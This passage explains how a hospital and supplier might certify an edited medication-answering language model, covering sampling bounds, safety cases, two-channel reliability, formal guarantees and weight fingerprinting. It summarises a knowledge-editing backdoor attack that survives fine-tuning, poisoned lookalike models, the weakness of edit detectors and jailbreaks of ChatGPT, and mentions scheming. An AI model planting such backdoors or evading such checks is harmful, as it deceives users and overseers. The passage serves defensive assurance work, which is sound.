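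The supplier could keep the total at 0.1% by allowing each of the ten edits 0.01%. Or it could give one difficult edit half the budget and divide the rest among the other nine.

Proving a small share by testing is expensive. The hospital's total limit is 1 in 10,000, so each of ten edits would get 1 in 100,000. For 99% confidence in all ten approvals together, the supplier would need 99.9% for each edit. The zero-failure rule then gives these sample sizes:

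| Each new version compared with | Limit per test | Clean requests per edit | Clean requests for ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest version | 1 in 100,000 | 690,800 | 6.9 million |
| The first approved version | 1 in 10,000 | 69,100 | 691,000 |

The ward would take almost eight years to produce 6.9 million requests, but less than ten months to produce 691,000. Comparing with the first version measures the total directly, so the supplier does not have to divide the limit.

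Formal bounds must also be added together if each one covers only the latest edit. The supplier can avoid this by proving a single bound on the combined weight changes since the first approval, which may be smaller than the sum if some changes partly cancel. Edits inside a locally invariant domain use none of the budget, however many the supplier makes.

Like the Baseline policy, comparison with the first version can still miss the loss of a later improvement. Suppose the supplier lowers the drug's maximum from 4 grams to 3 in March, and an edit to another drug accidentally restores the 4 grams in April. The first approved version also gave 4 grams, so the pharmacists would find the April version no worse. The third test in the draft criterion would catch the error, because it repeats the tests for every earlier correction.

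## From a proved bound to a decision to deploy

The supplier now has test results, a plan for later edits and perhaps a few proofs, and the hospital has to decide whether nurses may use the edited ward assistant. Many safety-critical industries base such decisions on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

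A safety case needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one framework for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) because it goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Two harmful changes in 84,100 requests to the ward assistant would be evidence. To support a claim about next year's patients, the supplier must also argue that the requests were a random sample, that the pharmacists could recognise harm, and that next year's requests will be similar.

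### The ward assistant's safety case

The main claim is that the edited ward assistant is safe enough to answer nurses' medication questions in this hospital until the next edit. Six narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Main evidence | What a formal guarantee could carry |
|---|---|---|
| The old model was acceptable for this use | Earlier approval, reviews and incident reports | Nothing |
| The edit does what was intended | Answers to listed and randomly drawn questions about the corrected drug | Little, because asking the questions is simpler |
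| Harmful changes are below the stated limit | The 20,000 dose questions and the pharmacists' comparison of random requests | Part of it: that certain answers stay the same |
| The limit holds for real users | The request log and knowledge of how the wards work | Only the calculation from sample to limit |
| The certified model is the one running | Fingerprints of the files and records of the settings | That the files match, but not where they came from |
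| Monitoring and fallback cover the rest | Tests of staff procedures and of a program that blocks overdoses | That program, if it is simple enough |

The hospital's limit on other requests only compares the edited model with the old one, so the old model's safety matters too. Suppose earlier reviews showed that at most 2 in 10,000 of the old model's answers were harmful. If the edit makes at most 1 in 10,000 answers worse, at most 3 in 10,000 will be harmful afterwards. If the supplier is 99% confident in each limit, it can be at least 98% confident in the total.

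This sum leaves out cases in which the edited model still gives the old maximum of 4 grams, which a comparison with the original model cannot detect. If 1% of requests ask for the corrected drug's maximum and the edit fails on 5% of them, 5 in 10,000 of all answers would be wrong, five times the limit on side effects. The supplier could test the edited model on about 460 such requests, drawn at random from the log. If every answer were correct, the supplier could be 99% confident that the edit fails on at most 1% of such requests, or 1 in 10,000 of all requests.

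A proof would help most with the claim about harmful changes. If the supplier could prove that the answers to a fifth of the ward's requests stay exactly the same, the pharmacists would have to sample only the other four fifths. They could then accept a slightly higher rate of harm among those requests, and their sample would shrink from 84,100 requests to about 67,300. Current methods cannot prove this for complete answers from a large model.

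No proof about the model can establish how people will use it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that a million safe miles in an autonomous vehicle may be weak evidence of later safety if other drivers become more aggressive around such vehicles. Similarly, once nurses trust the ward assistant, they may ask it about harder cases or check its answers less often.

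### Doubt about the assumptions

Suppose the supplier proves that, if the assumptions hold, the chance of a harmful side effect in any given hour is at most 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the specification is wrong, perhaps because it leaves out children's doses. The proof then sets no limit, so a cautious assessor counts harm as certain in that case. The overall chance is at most

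0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.010000001

A proved bound of 10⁻⁶ would have given a total of 0.010001. Tightening that bound to 10⁻⁹ lowers the total by only about a hundredth of one per cent, whereas halving the doubt about the specification roughly halves it.

It may be too pessimistic to assume that a wrong specification is certain to cause harm. If it led to harm in only one hour out of 1,000, the total would be about 10⁻⁵, which is still 10,000 times the proved figure.

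The assessor might also see a 1% chance that the ward's requests differ from those the proof covers, a 0.1% chance of an error in the verifier, and a 0.1% chance that the hospital is running other weights. Together with the doubt about the specification, the chance of at least one of these problems is at most 2.2%.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that British assessors commonly refuse, as a rule of thumb, to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this "claim limit" as an allowance for doubts about the safety requirements that never quite go away.

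### Software that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's method explicitly includes doubt in the calculation. It grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its design could conceivably have no faults.

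Demands that make one program fail are often hard for another as well, so two ordinary programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands do not make a system that fails once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by estimating the probability p_B that the simple channel, B, is not perfect. They call it perfect if it never fails dangerously, however long it runs. For the complex channel, A, they use the ordinary probability p_A of failing on a random demand.

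1. The system fails only if both channels fail, so it never fails if B is perfect.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is perfect does not depend on the particular demand. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail this time, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

In practice assessors know neither number exactly, and a single mistake could affect both. If A fails in a test, for example, they may start to wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would count against B too. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in a term C:

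P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce P_A × P_B to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the limit at about 10⁻⁵.

Another version uses confidence levels and the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

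The simple channel could be the dose guard, the conventional program that blocks overdoses, but not the ward assistant, because nobody would believe that a large language model is perfect. Suppose the edited model states an overdose in 1 of 10,000 answers, the guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and C is 10⁻⁵. The chance that an overdose reaches the nurse is then at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per request, about a ninth of what it would be without the guard.

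To justify the 1%, the supplier has to keep the guard simple. "Two 500 mg tablets every four hours" is 6 grams a day, and a program that had to work out that total from free text would be too complex for anyone to believe it was perfect. The supplier could instead make the ward assistant put the drug, the single dose and the interval in separate fields, and show the nurse only those fields. The guard would then need one multiplication and one comparison, which a supplier can prove correct with existing tools.

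The value of C is harder to justify. If the formulary gives the wrong maximum, the tests of the ward assistant and the guard will be wrong in the same way. An assessor who thinks there is a 1% chance of such an error and assumes the worst has to set C to 0.01, and then the guard hardly improves the bound. For the same reason, Littlewood and Rushby distinguish "proved correct" from "perfect".

A 2005 aircraft incident shows how a system's requirements can make a second channel ineffective. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. An independent device also monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The hospital should therefore let the dose guard block an answer by itself,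 even when there is no sign that the ward assistant is faulty.

A guard can also block a correct dose and delay treatment. Littlewood and Rushby count such failures separately, because adding a second channel makes them more likely.

### Proofs against a model of the world

The guarantees for edited models cover only the model's output. Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove limits on an AI system's effects on the world. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

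They consider testing inadequate for powerful systems, partly because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. Engineering theory has made up for the limits of experience before. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

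To prove that the ward assistant harms no patient, the supplier would need a formal definition of harm and a world model that covers how nurses act on the assistant's answers and how patients react to drugs. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to formalise and suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that most of the difficulty lies in these two inputs. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but only against internal bugs. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Biology is harder still. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one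 very simple cell, while predicting how a new virus affects people could require simulating whole bodies for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One reader objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the one made. Proving any DNA sequence harmless is infeasible, but proving that a synthesis machine cannot make certain listed pathogens is a much narrower task. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable, and that he expected AI to make such proofs easy to produce. Another participant agreed that this is possible for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. It is difficult to prove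 that the program harms nothing else, because the proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world could be harmed.

The main practical test of the idea, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed course. Dalrymple, who directed it, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, so the programme stopped funding specialised AI for the task and put more into tools for writing and checking proofs. It chose a formally verified firewall as its leading candidate for a first demonstration. Six months later, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) reported that £18 million had moved to the tools. The programme had also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but now considers timely agreement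 less likely.

These changes fit Omohundro's view of where proofs are practical. Conventional software also has a precedent in seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by security testers. But Ammann agrees with part of Dickson's diagnosis. As AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

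*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct, and that guarantees may apply to only some modules of a system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites recent work on learning world models whose simplification error can be measured. However, Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because mistakes in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits. But results about the general case do not rule out Omohundro's reply that a designer can choose a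 system that is easy to verify.

The dispute separates two claims about the ward assistant that are easy to confuse. With a simple guard, the hospital could prove that no dose above the formulary's maximum reaches the screen. The broader claim that no patient comes to harm can't be proved this way, so the hospital needs medical judgment and experience to support it.

### Checking which weights are running

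Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine described in a proof is the machine they are using. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to check. Ammann likewise says that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question.

This is a practical danger for edited models. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that knowledge editing appeals to attackers for the same reasons it is useful. It takes little compute, requires little data, doesn't slow the model down and usually leaves unrelated answers unchanged. They describe an attack that uses 15 examples and takes two minutes to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to chosen trigger words, which survives later fine-tuning. In other experiments they review, editing a single unethical answer into a model made it give unethical answers on other topics.

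Platforms such as Hugging Face, where people share model weights, do not verify how an uploaded model was made. An attacker can fine-tune a model to summarise news, hide a false fact in it, and publish it under a name similar to the original's. Youssef and colleagues argue that this threat matters even if most people use commercial chatbots whose developers control the weights, because organisations concerned about privacy often prefer models they can run themselves. A hospital could well be one of them. An employee with access to the weights could also tamper with a commercial model.

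Detecting a hidden edit afterwards is unreliable. Existing detectors need examples to learn from and struggle with some editing methods, particularly when the test questions differ from those examples. Youssef and colleagues therefore call for verifiable updates, meaning evidence that a published model really is the result of the changes its publisher describes. The supplier and the hospital could provide most of this evidence in four steps:

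1. The supplier compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the base model's files with the one its developer published. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint.
2. An assessor subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Outside the layer that the supplier says it edited, every difference must be exactly zero.
3. The assessor repeats the edit with the recorded settings and compares the result. For a single ROME edit there is a further check. Apart from rounding, the difference must be a matrix of rank one, and a second edit hidden in the same layer would usually raise the rank.
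4. The hospital's server computes the fingerprint of the files it loads, and the hospital compares it with the one in the certificate. The number format, software and standing instructions to the model must match as well.

These steps can show that nobody added an edit after the base model's release, but not that the base model itself had no backdoor. Random testing is weak here too, because none of the 84,100 requests would probably activate a backdoor with a rare trigger. The hospital has to trust the base model's developer or rely on safeguards outside the model, such as the dose guard.

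### Monitoring and fallback

After deployment, pharmacists could review 100 random answers a week. If harmful answers occurred at a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would find one about every two years, so this review cannot confirm that the limit holds. It can reveal a much higher rate. At 1 in 100, they would have a 63% chance of finding a harmful answer in the first week.

Checking the assumptions is often faster. Ammann's programme includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model behind a guarantee. The ward assistant's limit assumed that 2% of requests concern children. In a week of 16,800 requests, a rise to 3% would mean about 504 such requests instead of 336, far more than chance would explain. The hospital could then suspend the limit and ask for a new sample before anyone was harmed.

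Returning to the previous version would be a mistake because it gives the old maximum of 4 grams. A safer fallback is to switch off the ward assistant's answers about doses and show the nurse the relevant page of the formulary.

### How frontier developers use safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has published outlines of several. One is an "inability argument" that a model lacks the skills to carry out a dangerous cyberattack. Another is about keeping a model under control.

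Feakins and colleagues find that this work departs from established practice. Most of it argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers base their safety case mainly on decisions made throughout design, with testing as one step among many, and update it until the aircraft leaves service. By that standard, the ward assistant's supplier should also record why it chose this editing method and layer, and revise its safety case after every edit.

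No published frontier safety case appears to use a proved bound on a model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A proved bound would not remove this problem.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a safety case for an invented company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They could build on a case that Google DeepMind had published about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. But frontier developers do not currently give their customers safety cases for the models they sell, so the ward assistant's supplier would have to show largely from its own evidence that the old model was acceptable.

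People make the final decision to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for the EU's AI Act, draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers AI management. A company's decision about its own model is more like a provider's declaration than certification by an independent body.

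Barrett and colleagues worry that decision-makers may approve a safety case they do not understand, especially when time is short and AI has written much of the document. They propose that the person who decides should show that they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and should list what they do not understand. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. At the hospital, a tester could ask the medical director what would happen if the formulary listed the wrong maximum. A director who answers that the dose guard would catch the error does not understand the case well enough to approve it.
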